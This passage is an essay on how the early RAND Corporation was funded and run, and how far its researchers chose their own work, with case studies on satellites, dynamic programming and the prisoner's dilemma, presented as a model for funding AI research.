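# RAND's practice of funding researchers with little direction, and its use as a model for AI research

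## What was RAND, and when were its researchers most free?

The RAND Corporation, whose name is short for "research and development", is a non-profit research organisation in Santa Monica, California. It began in 1946 as Project RAND, a standing research contract between the US Army Air Forces (from 1947 the US Air Force) and the Douglas Aircraft Company. In 1948 it became an independent corporation and kept the contract. For roughly its first fifteen years, the Air Force supplied most of its income and let its researchers choose many of their own questions. They worked on satellites, nuclear strategy, game theory and some of the first programs in artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who want to fund AI research today take the Air Force's arrangement with RAND as their model.

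### From wartime science to a contract

RAND grew out of operations research, the use of mathematics and measurement to improve military operations. American bombers in the Pacific had to fly very long distances, so civilian scientists working for the Army Air Forces proposed stripping the armour from the B-29 to save weight. According to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, this contradicted official doctrine, because planners assumed that an unprotected plane would fall to Japanese attack. The lighter bombers outran the Japanese defences, and more of them returned. By the end of the war, every Air Forces unit had its own operations research department.

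General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had watched scientists and engineers produce radar, the proximity fuze and the atomic bomb, and he expected research to matter even more in later wars, according to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*. He wanted to keep such people at work after World War II. In a report to the Secretary of War, he argued that the country had not yet found a lasting way for the services, industry and the universities to work together. "Scientific planning must be years in advance of the actual research and development work," he wrote.

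*RAND and the Information Evolution* (Ware, 2008), a history by an engineer who spent much of his career at RAND, gives the fullest chronology of what followed. On 1 October 1945 Arnold met four men at Hamilton Field, an air base in California: Donald Douglas, the head of Douglas Aircraft; his chief engineer, Arthur Raymond; Raymond's assistant, Frank Collbohm; and Edward Bowles of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had brought Raymond and Collbohm to the Pentagon during the war to study the B-29. Project RAND started work in December and spent $640 in its first month. The letter of contract followed on 2 March 1946. Prasad and Schneider report that Arnold and General Curtis LeMay had by then found $10 million in unspent war funds to start the project. The contract defined it as "a continuing program of scientific study and research" that would give the Air Force independent and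 objective analyses.

### Independence, and what Ford paid for

Douglas Aircraft was an awkward home for RAND because it sold aeroplanes to the Air Force, which RAND advised. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997), the most detailed scholarly account of RAND's early research, finds that Douglas's managers had concluded by 1948 that the apparent conflict of interest was hurting their chances of winning aircraft orders. Ware writes that rival manufacturers were reluctant to show their plans to a division of a competitor. RAND's researchers also felt out of place in a firm organised around products.

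In February 1948 the Air Force's chief of staff wrote to Donald Douglas to approve RAND's separation from his company. On 14 May RAND became a non-profit corporation under Californian law. Its stated aim was to promote "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes" for the welfare and security of the United States. Collbohm signed the articles of incorporation with Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, and Lawrence Henderson, RAND's associate director. The first board of trustees consisted of these three and eight outsiders, including the presidents of the California Institute of Technology and the University of Illinois. None of the eight came from the Air Force or Douglas. The Air Force contract moved to the new corporation on 1 November. RAND no longer belonged to an aircraft manufacturer, and the Air Force was its client but not its owner.

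The new corporation also needed working capital. Three banks had offered lines of credit on condition that RAND raise further money elsewhere, and the Ford Foundation, a large private charity, supplied it. Accounts of Ford's help differ. According to Ware, the foundation agreed at the end of July 1948 to make an interest-free loan and guarantee a private bank loan, which together secured $1 million. Hounshell also describes a loan and a pledge of security to commercial lenders, and one page from the Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, gives the same total as Ware. Another of its pages, *RAND Corporation*, puts the loan alone at $1 million, with the guarantee in addition. Prasad and Schneider call the money a grant.

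Ford's support in 1948 is better described as a loan and guarantee than as a grant. The word "grant" probably comes from later events. In 1952, Ford enlarged its loan so that RAND could begin RAND-sponsored research, which RAND paid for from its own funds instead of a client's contract. Ware counts this enlargement as the first of many Ford grants. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because in 1948 Ford used its credit to help establish RAND, while the Air Force provided the steady money for research.

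### RAND around 1950

By 1948 RAND employed more than 200 professionals, including mathematicians, engineers, physicists, chemists, economists and psychologists. Soon after independence it had seven research departments. Hounshell gives each department's share of the research budget in the first half of 1949.

| Department | Share of research budget |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 29% |
| Electronics | 20% |
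| Aircraft | 13% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Social Science | 11% |
| Nuclear Physics | 9% |
| Economics | 6% |

Missiles, electronics and aircraft received 62% of the money, although RAND is commonly pictured as a house of game theorists and strategists. Mathematics, social science and economics, the departments behind much of RAND's later academic reputation, together received 29%, the same share as missiles alone. Budget share is a poor guide to how many researchers worked at RAND in each field, however, because the Electronics Department spent most of its allotment on contracts with outside firms such as the Radio Corporation of America and Bell Telephone Laboratories.

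RAND's people liked to call it "a university without students", a phrase Hounshell finds repeatedly in their writings from the first fifteen years. The resemblance was partly deliberate. Departments followed academic disciplines so that researchers could move to a university and back, and staff published in the journals of their own fields. Project teams drew members from several departments. The resemblance had limits, because RAND did a great deal of secret work and had a single dominant client, the Air Force, with problems it wanted solved.

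### Vannevar Bush and the case for free research

RAND's founders worked at a time when scientists could ask for freedom and expect to be heard. Before the Second World War, many American scientists had been wary of government money because it might bring government control. The war changed their minds, as Stokes recounts in *Completing the Bush Model*. Vannevar Bush did the most to turn this new attitude into policy. He was an electrical engineer who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that oversaw America's wartime science. President Roosevelt asked him in November 1944 for recommendations on science after the war, according to Bush's letter of transmittal, and Bush delivered them to President Truman in July 1945.

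That answer, *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". Bush argued that new products and processes rest on new principles, which people develop "by research in the purest realms of science" (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025). Because many of the most important discoveries come from experiments undertaken for quite different purposes, he argued, a funder who demands a visible use in advance will turn away some of the work that would have proved most useful. He wrote that progress on a broad front comes from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice" (quoted in Big Think), and that research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected on short-term support". His five principles for a new funding agency included providing stable money over a period of years and leaving control of the research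 to the universities and institutes that received it.

Bush's wartime record is poor evidence that scientists do best when nobody directs them. The Manhattan Project, the largest programme under his oversight, had one goal and a deadline, and Bush himself wrote of removing wartime barriers and recovering freedom of inquiry. Hounshell writes that scientists "leveraged their wartime successes" to argue for abundant and unfettered research, but those successes showed what scientists could do with money and urgency.

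Bush's view did not prevail in Washington either. Congress took five years to create the agency he wanted, the National Science Foundation (NSF). In 1950 the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission still supplied over 90% of the federal research budget, and most government science money went to applied work, according to Prasad and Schneider. They nonetheless argue that no organisation embodied Bush's model more than RAND. Hounshell also connects RAND's devotion to new knowledge with what Bush meant by basic research. The connection is real but loose, because Bush had in mind scientists who followed their curiosity wherever it led, whereas RAND's researchers chose their questions within a broad standing purpose, the future of air power.

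### Four terms for paying researchers

Here, "minimal direction" means that the funder sets a broad purpose and the researchers choose the questions and methods. RAND's anniversary volume *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996) lists among the founding principles that RAND itself would determine the subjects and directions of its research "as much as possible". The qualification was needed because the Air Force could still ask for particular studies. RAND's first assignment was a satellite design that LeMay wanted within three weeks.

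"Minimal direction" describes who picks the problem, while the other terms describe what the money is tied to. Project-based funding pays for a specific piece of work with stated aims, usually after experts have reviewed a proposal. The NSF has mainly funded research this way. Its first award, for example, was $10,300 to the Institute for Cancer Research for work in biology.

Person-based funding supports researchers for who they are and what they have already done. RAND paid the mathematician John von Neumann $200 a month, about an average salary then, for the thoughts he had while shaving. Officially, he owed RAND a general theory of war. Nobody could have reviewed that as a project plan, and RAND was buying a share of his attention.

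Block funding goes to an institution, which decides how to divide it among people and subjects. The Air Force's payments to RAND worked largely this way. RAND's management split the money among the departments, and Prasad and Schneider write that department heads could then spend their budgets as they saw fit.

These arrangements don't always occur together. An institute with a block grant may direct its staff closely, and a researcher with a generous project grant may have a good deal of freedom. In its best years, RAND combined block funding from outside, minimal direction inside and a strong preference for taking chances on individual researchers, so a funder cannot tell from a good result there alone which of the three was responsible.

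### Which years count

Most historical accounts put RAND's best years before the 1960s, the decade that people who recommend the RAND model often associate with it. Prasad and Schneider call RAND the world's most productive research organisation between 1945 and 1960, although their article's summary puts its best period at two decades. Hounshell ends his study in 1962, and the Air Force was RAND's principal supporter up to then. Bruno Augenstein, a physical scientist central to RAND's missile and space studies, remembered 1946 to the early 1960s as "a golden age" for space work.

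None of these writers measured how free the researchers were from year to year. Prasad and Schneider judge output, Hounshell traces the source of the money, and Augenstein recalls one programme he took part in. The end date has some support because several changes happened close together. The Air Force's share of RAND's outside funding fell from 95% at the start to 68% in 1959, the year the Air Force froze RAND's budget. New clients brought their own standards and were less tolerant of loose scheduling. From 1961 a group of RAND's researchers left for Robert McNamara's Pentagon, and in 1966 RAND decided to move into domestic social policy.

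The starting date is also a little doubtful, because until late 1948 the project belonged to an aircraft company whose habits its researchers disliked. The decade from independence to the budget freeze of 1959 is probably a better estimate of when they were most free than the whole period from 1946.

RAND still had much of its old independence in the 1960s. The Air Force contract continued throughout the decade, and kept the name Project RAND until 1976 by the anniversary volume's dates, or 1978 by Ware's. When the Secretary of the Air Force tried to restrict RAND in 1962, Collbohm refused to compromise and got the existing terms renewed. RAND also produced some well-known work in these years. RAND's *Our History* highlights Paul Baran's 1964 study *On Distributed Communications*, an early design for the kind of network that became the internet, and the RAND Tablet, a device for writing and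 drawing directly into a computer.

Neither is clear evidence that researchers were free under the Air Force in the 1960s. Baran left Hughes Aircraft in 1959, drawn by the reputation for intellectual freedom that RAND had earned over the previous decade. Ware notes that from about that year, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, rather than the Air Force, funded much of RAND's computer research.

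## How were RAND's researchers chosen, paid and supervised?

The Air Force funded RAND under a broad contract. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president until 1967, and his managers divided the money among the departments, and each department head decided whom to employ. Neither the managers nor the department heads had to clear a researcher's project with the Air Force in advance, although the Air Force and RAND's managers had other ways to influence what people worked on.

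### From the contract to the department heads

According to RAND's anniversary volume, the contract rested on two principles besides RAND's right to choose its own subjects where possible. RAND would study nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, including broad policy, with special attention to long-term questions. Its analysts would work closely with the Air Force and have ready access to decision-makers, but they would not have to defend the service's doctrine. The breadth of the mandate mattered as much as the right to choose, because a researcher who may pick any question about air power has much more freedom than one limited to bomber maintenance.

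These principles did not include a formal right to refuse requests, but RAND could refuse them in practice because Collbohm was willing to lose business. In late 1953 RAND briefed a Defense Department committee, chaired by von Neumann, on the case for an intercontinental ballistic missile. The committee accepted RAND's recommendations, and some of its members and several senior Air Force officials then asked whether RAND would take on the missile's systems engineering. Bruno Augenstein, who led RAND's missile project, urged Collbohm to consider the offer. Collbohm turned it down because he thought the job would change RAND unacceptably, and other firms took it.

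Augenstein tells this story in Digby's *Early RAND* (2001), a selection of recollections from RAND's alumni newsletter. Many of the recollections were written by twenty-one of Collbohm's associates for a supplement in his honour, and the newsletter's editors did not guarantee their accuracy. Because the contributors liked RAND and were proud of its independence, their stories about pressure and orders from above deserve more weight than their praise.

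Collbohm also threatened the Air Force. In his 1962 dispute with its Secretary, he said the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it down. According to Hounshell, the Secretary's deputy complained of negotiating "with a gun at our head". The threat worked because the Air Force had come to depend heavily on RAND. A new institute whose funder didn't depend on it would lack this protection, even with the same contract.

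The Air Force contracts also brought in fees, which RAND could spend more freely than the rest of the money. Marvin Lavin, who joined in 1952, remembered that Collbohm used them to buy first-class seats on the flights to Washington, which took seven to ten hours. Prasad and Schneider write that RAND's profits also paid for basic research. These profits, along with the Ford Foundation's loans and grants, helped fund RAND-sponsored research.

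Department heads controlled hiring as well as their budgets, and some hired people from well outside their fields. The mathematics department took on an anthropologist, and the aeronautics department a medical doctor. But a head could also pass the client's wishes straight to his staff. Lavin recalls that Gene Root, who ran the Aircraft Department, often visited the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters in Washington, and promised it "quick and dirty" studies. His staff were not free to decline these studies, and worked frantically on them for a week or two after he came home.

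Collbohm could overrule the department heads. Bill Graham, an engineer, describes a management meeting in the 1960s at which nearly everybody voted against one of Collbohm's proposals. Collbohm counted the one or two votes in favour, added his own and announced that the ayes had it. RAND also disbanded its Psychology Research Department, even though the Air Force had adopted the department's training methods for its air defence centres. When a colleague asked why, Collbohm answered that he could take psychologists one at a time but not as a group.

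### Hiring people before choosing problems

Nicholas Rescher argues in *Early RAND as a Talent Incubator* that between 1948 and 1958 RAND hired promising people and let them find the problems. Most research organisations choose a problem first and then look for people to work on it. Rescher, a philosopher who appears among the early RAND people in Digby's collection, writes that almost all the recruits were between 25 and 35, and that their youth made them cheaper to hire. Prasad and Schneider put the average age of the staff in 1950 at under 30. People of that age still had a reputation to make, and few had outside commitments that would take them away from Santa Monica.

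John Williams, a mathematician and Collbohm's fifth hire, did much of the early recruiting. He persuaded General LeMay, who supervised RAND for the Air Force, that the project needed social scientists as well as engineers. In 1947 he held an invitation-only conference in New York. His guests included the political scientist Bernard Brodie, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the economist Charles Hitch, the sociologist Hans Speier and the screenwriter Leo Rosten. Many of the guests joined RAND, drawn by the promise of influence, work across disciplines and complete intellectual freedom.

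Williams tested candidates mostly by talking to them. In December 1947 he invited Joseph Goldsen, a social scientist in New York, to spend a week at RAND at its expense, so that each could assess the other. Nobody seems to have asked Goldsen for a research proposal. After three days of secret conversations, he wrote a memo in which he described RAND as part solid, part liquid and part gas, and said he would like to join.

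Engineers could also join RAND through an ordinary job application. Bob Holliday, who was finishing a degree at the University of Southern California, applied after his wife showed him an article about RAND in the local newspaper. He had one interview and started in February 1949 at $285 a month. His group leader assigned his first task, estimating the size and weight of the pumps that future rocket engines would need.

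Holliday's start does not fit Rescher's claim that RAND left its recruits "to their own devices, virtually without supervision". Rescher was most interested in the logicians and social scientists, and his description probably fits them and the mathematicians better than it fits a new engineer in the missiles group. Missiles had the largest share of the research budget at the time, so Holliday's experience may have been common.

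RAND also paid for small amounts of many people's time. Von Neumann's $200 a month was about 70% of what Holliday earned for working full time. Phyllis Greifinger, a physicist, became a consultant to the Engineering Department in 1955. She chose her own hours, could work at home and took time off to have children. Other consultants came for a day or for the summer. When Graham was studying defence against ballistic missiles, Collbohm telephoned the physicists Luis Alvarez and Edwin McMillan, who came for all-day discussions. Von Neumann and several others followed. Collbohm wanted them to criticise the team's ideas and, if they could, suggest their own.

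Rescher takes the later careers of RAND's recruits as proof that the arrangement worked. He counts four Nobel Prize winners, five assistant secretaries of defense and a president of the University of California among the people of RAND's first decade. Coyne and Bills, two economists who replied to him, accept that RAND was exceptional at nurturing young talent but deny that this shows a gain for society. They argue that the same people might have done more valuable work elsewhere, and that RAND's military work distorted the academic disciplines it touched. These careers are also limited as evidence for the benefits of freedom, because Williams and his colleagues were looking for outstanding people, some of whom would have won prizes under closer supervision too.

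### What took the place of orders

Even with few instructions, researchers had strong reasons to work on the Air Force's problems. Hounshell finds that many at RAND saw its mission as "nothing short of the salvation of the human race", and that the most fervent researchers were also the most fiercely independent. RAND did not test recruits for their political opinions. The historian Alex Abella, whom Prasad and Schneider quote, says it did not need to, because people knew what they were joining.

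Some valuable researchers cared much more about technical problems than about how the solutions would be used. Jess Marcum worked out how nuclear radiation travels through different materials and became a national authority on it. His friend Sam Cohen, a RAND physicist, writes that Marcum was devoted to his country but had hardly any interest in military matters. Cohen asked him to check the radiation calculations for the neutron bomb, and Marcum agreed mainly because the mathematics fascinated him. RAND could benefit from Marcum's work without directing him, because colleagues who cared about weapons brought him their problems.

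Having the Air Force as its main client also limited what RAND's researchers could choose to work on. Ed Barlow, who joined the Electronics Department in December 1948, recalls in Digby's collection that Collbohm did not want RAND to work for the Army, the Navy or the Department of Defense, because he wanted the Air Force to trust that RAND was devoted to its mission alone. The rule had exceptions, such as a study of the effects of nuclear weapons that the Atomic Energy Commission had requested by 1950. But in 1960, when Barlow told Collbohm that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to find others, Collbohm said that he could, but that there would be no money to pay him, and Barlow left.

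Access to secret information was another reason for researchers to choose military subjects over others. New staff worked in a separate area until they received a security clearance, which took a few months in Holliday's case. Once cleared, they could use information that few universities could have offered. RAND's anniversary volume describes wide access to the Air Force's operations, technology, intelligence and plans, and visits to factories, depots and flight lines.

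Secrecy also divided RAND internally. Nuclear work required a further clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicists who did it sat apart from everyone else. In the early years, only the head of the Physics Division and Collbohm were cleared to discuss the hydrogen bomb. Collbohm left the division largely alone, and former members thought the security rules were part of the reason.

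RAND's managers tried hard to get people to talk to each other. Rescher recalls that young researchers only had to obtain a clearance and work on the premises during business hours. RAND also urged them to keep their office doors open, so they looked in on one another and began to collaborate. Rescher thinks this was the secret of RAND's success. Williams designed RAND's building, which it occupied in 1953, to bring people from different departments together. Managers also urged mathematicians and physicists to learn the ideas engineers and economists were using, according to Invention & Technology.

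RAND did not strictly enforce its working hours. One spring day in 1951, Cohen and Marcum went to lunch and then spent the afternoon at the racetrack. Marcum then devised a system for betting on horses and took leave. He spent about a year in Las Vegas, until the bookmakers barred him, and RAND then took him back.

Colleagues controlled quality more than managers did. Researchers passed their drafts around and got plentiful, combative comments. New ideas had to survive what RAND called "murder boards", sessions in which colleagues attacked an argument before outsiders could. Barlow remembers reviews of this kind before any work left the building, but no pressure from management for a particular result. The economist Burton Klein says that Collbohm read every Research Memorandum, one of RAND's series of reports, and then walked round to talk to the author. Collbohm liked to manage by asking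 questions, a habit he said he had learned from Donald Douglas.

Severe review could also stop good work. In RAND's anniversary volume, the defence analyst Carl Builder writes that people with radical ideas often had to face sceptical colleagues and nervous managers before they faced the Air Force. A new idea could make a specialist's knowledge less valuable, so specialists had a motive to attack it, while managers worried about offending clients. Builder credits RAND's reputation for innovation more to people with the courage to fight than to its research environment. He arrived at the end of the 1960s and did not see the early years himself, but the motives he describes would have existed then too. Reviews like these reward stubborn people as well as people who are right.

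### How far the freedom went

Researchers in the 1950s could usually pursue subjects that Collbohm disliked. Charles Wolf's first project, in 1956, was a theory of foreign aid. He used a model to relate American aid to economic growth and to the results of provincial elections in South and Southeast Asia. Collbohm did not favour foreign aid, and he responded to the first briefing by saying that it showed "a lot of work". Wolf understood that Collbohm was unconvinced, perhaps because the method seemed too mechanical. But Collbohm never interfered with the review of the study, which Princeton published in 1960.

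The Air Force chose some subjects, though researchers could change the question. In 1951 it asked RAND where to put new overseas bases for its bombers. The researchers decided it was more important to know whether the bombers would survive a Soviet attack, and studied that instead.

Two accounts disagree about how RAND's study of Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, began. In Graham's version, RAND undertook the study although the Air Force was "dead set against" it. LeMay telephoned Collbohm to stop it and threatened to cancel RAND's contract. Collbohm told him to go ahead and cancel it, and promised that the story would be in all the papers the next morning. Prasad and Schneider write that the Air Force commissioned the study to show that Polaris was inferior to its own bombers. In both versions RAND reported favourably on Polaris, which is good evidence that its researchers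 could reach unwelcome conclusions. Only Graham's version, if correct, would also show that they could choose what to study.

RAND defended its conclusions against other sponsors as well. In 1962 two of its consultants evaluated the strategic hamlet programme, a new scheme in South Vietnam, and found less progress than the sponsor had hoped. The sponsor wrote a two-page rebuttal and wanted RAND to attach it to every copy of the report. Larry Henderson, RAND's vice president in Washington, refused. The sponsor dropped the demand after he said that RAND would otherwise never work for it again.

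Researchers had less protection against their own president, Collbohm. He had been hostile to civil defence since the Second World War, when he had to disguise Douglas's factories from the air and his colleagues apparently teased him about it. Herman Kahn, one of RAND's best-known strategists, argued for civil defence in the 1950s. Digby writes that Kahn felt squelched by Collbohm and left to found his own institute, although RAND had let him lecture on the subject at home and abroad.

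By 1964 Collbohm was also giving direct orders about what to study. In April of that year he told Guy Pauker, RAND's only political scientist specialising in Southeast Asia, that RAND was not doing enough about Vietnam. Pauker replied that American involvement would be a big mistake and that he wanted to keep RAND out of it. Collbohm overruled him. Pauker could still choose his question from about 25 topics that a State Department official had listed, and he picked the motives of the Vietcong, the communist insurgents. His team's first interviews suggested that the insurgents were highly dedicated and would be very hard to defeat.

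Early in 1965 Collbohm put another researcher, Leon Gouré, in charge of the project. Gouré used it mainly to study bombing, and reported that the bombing was devastating the enemy's morale. According to Digby, Collbohm chose him to counter claims from Pauker's project that airpower was ineffective. If Digby is right, RAND's president replaced a project's leader because he disliked its findings, which is a much more serious interference than choosing a subject. This happened after RAND's freest years, so it is a poor guide to the 1950s. But it shows that much of the researchers' freedom depended on Collbohm's judgement, which nobody inside RAND could easily overrule.

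Researchers had less freedom in publishing than in other parts of their work. Barlow says they understood that they should not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles, and much of the work was secret. RAND also expected a written version of any briefing that staff gave elsewhere, so that it could keep a record and check for secrets. Kahn avoided this rule for some time by calling his briefings "discussions", until the Air Force's chief of staff heard one and asked for copies of the report. RAND had a separate series of papers for researchers' contributions to their own academic fields. According to the catalogue entry for Digby's collection, researchers usually wrote these papers in their own time, and the papers did not need rigorous peer review. Clients therefore did not pay directly for some of RAND's scholarly writing.

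### How much of its research did RAND choose?

Several writers give figures for RAND's independence, but they count different things. Prasad and Schneider take theirs from *The RAND Corporation* (1966), a book-length case study by the political scientist Bruce Smith. Rescher gives his own estimate, and *Top Hand at Rand*, a 1960s *Time* article, gives one that seems to contradict it.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Given by |
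|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | RAND's work under Air Force contracts | 1950s | Prasad and Schneider, from Smith |
| 7% | RAND's work for other sponsors | 1950s | Prasad and Schneider, from Smith |
| 95%, falling to 68% | The Air Force's share of money from outside | RAND's start to 1959 | Prasad and Schneider, from Smith |
| About 25% | Research with little or no immediate military bearing | 1948–58 | Rescher |
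| 95% | "Brainpower" in pure military research | Collbohm's presidency | Time |

Subtracting 56% and 7% from the total leaves 37%, and Prasad and Schneider conclude that RAND could spend more than a third of its capacity on its own agenda in basic research. That does not follow from the subtraction alone, because the remainder might also include administration or time between projects. It is also hard to see who would have paid for so much independent work if the Air Force had not done so through its contracts. If fees on client work had covered all of it, clients would have paid RAND an extra 59 cents for every dollar of research they bought (37 divided by 63). A non-profit contractor is very unlikely to have earned fees that high, and the Ford Foundation's money probably could not have made up the difference every year.

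A more likely explanation is that some of the 37% was research the Air Force paid for but had not requested. The 56% would then count only work that RAND did for a specific Air Force purpose, which is consistent with the Air Force providing 95% of outside money. The figures may also come from different years. Either way, "over a third" is weak evidence of how much money RAND could spend entirely as it chose.

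Rescher's figure of a quarter is based on the subject of the research, not on who chose it. It covers work on game theory, applied mathematics, computing, economics and public policy, which he says RAND's leaders probably accepted in order to keep a first-rate staff. The Air Force had little reason to order such work, so researchers presumably chose most of it. They also chose some of the military work. A study that RAND began against LeMay's wishes, for example, would count as military research in Rescher's terms, even though no client had asked for it. A quarter is therefore better read as a rough minimum than as an estimate of the share of research that RAND chose.

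Time's figure would leave only 5% for non-military work. Part of the difference probably comes from the dates, since Rescher's account stops in 1958 and Time's covers Collbohm's whole presidency. The definitions may differ too. A journalist might count a new method in applied mathematics as military research, even if it had no immediate military bearing, because the Air Force was paying for it and hoped to use it.

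None of these figures measures how often a researcher, rather than a client or manager, chose the question. The recollections suggest that this varied a good deal. Marcum followed the mathematics that interested him, while the Aircraft Department's staff had less choice after one of Root's trips to Washington. RAND's staff could often choose their questions even within the Air Force's main contract, so a funder who set aside a quarter or a third of an institute's budget for free research and directed the rest would give its researchers less freedom than RAND's had.

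## What did RAND's researchers produce, and did freedom produce it?

RAND's reputation rests on a fairly small number of results, which people who recommend its way of working usually cite as proof that researchers do better when left free. The record is more mixed. The Air Force asked for some of the best-known work, researchers found the subjects of other work themselves, and two of the largest studies RAND organised in its early years failed.

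### A satellite report in under a month

RAND wrote its first report in a hurry. The Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics had been developing the ideas of captured German rocket engineers since 1945, and General LeMay did not want the Army Air Forces to fall behind. James Lipp's missiles group, then still part of Douglas Aircraft, wrote 324 pages in less than a month, as Hounshell reports. The group delivered *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* in May 1946, two days before the Navy's report arrived, according to Bruno Augenstein's essay in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996).

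Lipp's engineers concluded that existing technology could put a satellite into orbit. They argued for a multistage rocket, suggested parallel work on two kinds of fuel, and expected satellites to be useful for reconnaissance, communications and weather forecasting. In a later paper, Lipp asked readers to imagine the consternation in America if another country launched a satellite first, which the Soviet Union did in 1957.

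Accounts of the report's influence differ. Invention & Technology credits it with starting the work that let the United States respond quickly to the Soviet launch. Carl Builder writes in RAND's anniversary volume that the report attracted little attention in 1946, and that RAND may have anticipated the Air Force's future in space without shaping it.

Builder's view of the 1946 report seems right, though RAND's later space work had more effect. The Air Force kept paying for satellite studies, and in 1954 nearly 200 named researchers contributed to Project Feed Back, a plan for a satellite that would send pictures to the ground electronically. The Air Force based a programme on this plan, but the programme lost out to Corona, a Central Intelligence Agency satellite that dropped its film back to earth. RAND's researchers had also proposed recovering film this way, although Corona's builders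 chose a different spacecraft design.

Lipp's group had very little freedom in 1946. The client picked the subject and set a three-week deadline, and the engineers still produced one of RAND's most widely cited reports.

### Dynamic programming

Richard Bellman was a tenured mathematician at Stanford when he came to RAND as a consultant in the summer of 1949. He asked Ed Paxson, who was running RAND's study of bombing campaigns, what RAND was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decision processes, and Bellman took up the subject. He tells the story in his autobiography, which Dreyfus excerpts at length in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*.

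In a multistage decision process, each choice changes the situation in which a person makes the next one. Checking every possible sequence quickly becomes hopeless. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, avoids most of this work through what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first choice is, the remaining choices must be the best ones for the situation it leads to. If V(s, n) is the most that anyone can gain from situation s with n steps left, then

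V(s, n) = the largest value, over all choices a, of [ r(s, a) + V(s′, n − 1) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate gain from choice a, and s′ is the situation that follows. The calculation starts with the last step and works backwards. With 100 possible situations, it needs only 100 × 10 × 20 = 20,000 comparisons.

One of Bellman's early examples was the "gold-mining equation", which he says came out of the analysis of repeated bombing strikes. Suppose that two mines hold amounts x and y of gold, and that there is a single digging machine. In the first mine the machine works with probability p₁ and extracts a fraction r₁ of the gold. Otherwise it breaks for good and yields nothing. The second mine has its own p₂ and r₂. A bomber that attacks one of two targets, and may not come back, presents much the same problem. The most gold that the owner can expect, f(x, y), is the larger of two amounts:

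- p₁ × [ r₁x + f((1 − r₁)x, y) ], from digging in the first mine
- p₂ × [ r₂y + f(x, (1 − r₂)y) ], from digging in the second

A formula for f is hard to find, but the best decision is easy to state. The owner should dig in the first mine whenever p₁r₁x / (1 − p₁) is larger than p₂r₂y / (1 − p₂). Each side is the expected gold from digging in that mine divided by the chance of losing the machine there. Bellman was intrigued because he had never seen an equation whose solution was easiest to state as an action. He later made policies, or rules for what to do in each situation, central to his theory.

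Bellman's work on dynamic programming took years and did not follow a plan. He joined RAND full time in 1952 and published his book *Dynamic Programming* in 1957. He admitted that he should have seen how to apply the method to control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, several years before he did. He took up numerical solutions reluctantly, and partly because digital computers were becoming available.

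In his best-known story about RAND, Bellman said that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide mathematical research from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". He was probably wrong about Wilson, who took office only in 1953, after Bellman had used the term in print. Bellman may still have remembered the general mood correctly. If so, even a researcher with so much freedom felt that he should disguise his work.

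Bellman needed freedom to develop dynamic programming over eight years, but he also needed someone to show him a good problem. He had wanted to work on analytic number theory since he was sixteen, and his post at Stanford would have let him do that until he was seventy. He gave it up because RAND's problems interested him and he could see uses for the answers. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says that Paxson's bombing project and other RAND work supplied much of the motivation for dynamic programming.

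### The prisoner's dilemma

In January 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, tested John Nash's new idea of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. They devised a game whose equilibrium was bad for both players. They then asked two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, who headed RAND's mathematics department, to play it 100 times for payoffs in cents. In each round, the players chose without knowing each other's choice.

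| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | Alchian +½, Williams +1 | Alchian −1, Williams +2 |
| **Alchian defects** | Alchian +1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams +½ |

Alchian and Williams each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would earn more if they both cooperated. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave the game its name, with a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess.

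If the players had defected every time, Alchian would have ended with nothing and Williams with 50 cents. Instead, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. They both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. Alchian won 40 cents and Williams 65. According to the economist Barkley Rosser, whose second-hand account Econlib (2013) reprinted, Williams tried to cooperate first and Alchian was slow to respond. Cooperation broke down just before the end.

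Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people were one long game, not a hundred separate tests. He was right, but the players' behaviour is still hard to reconcile with the theory. Both knew when the game would end, so neither had a reason to cooperate in round 100. That removed the reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

Flood and Dresher chose this question themselves, and it cost RAND almost nothing. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reports six experiments and analyses on how well game theory fits the way people play and bargain, and suggests changes to the theory. The prisoner's dilemma has since become a standard model in economics, political science and biology, but it was less useful to the Air Force. Charles Hitch, who led RAND's economics department, called game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes,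 because its mathematicians could not handle conflicts with many moves, changing players and irrational behaviour.

### Where to put the bombers

The Air Force's 1951 request for advice on overseas bases led to RAND's most celebrated study. Early jet bombers had a short range, so the Air Force stationed many of them near the Soviet Union. Its planners assumed they would have enough warning of a war to strike first. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, and his team saw that the Soviet Union could easily attack bases so close to it.

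Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, had 32 bases in Europe and Asia, according to Prasad and Schneider. Low-flying Soviet planes could have slipped under the radar and destroyed the bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. In 1954 Wohlstetter's team recommended keeping the bombers at dispersed bases in the United States. LeMay, who now led Strategic Air Command, resisted because he thought he would lose some control over the nuclear force, so Wohlstetter took the case to the Secretary of Defense.

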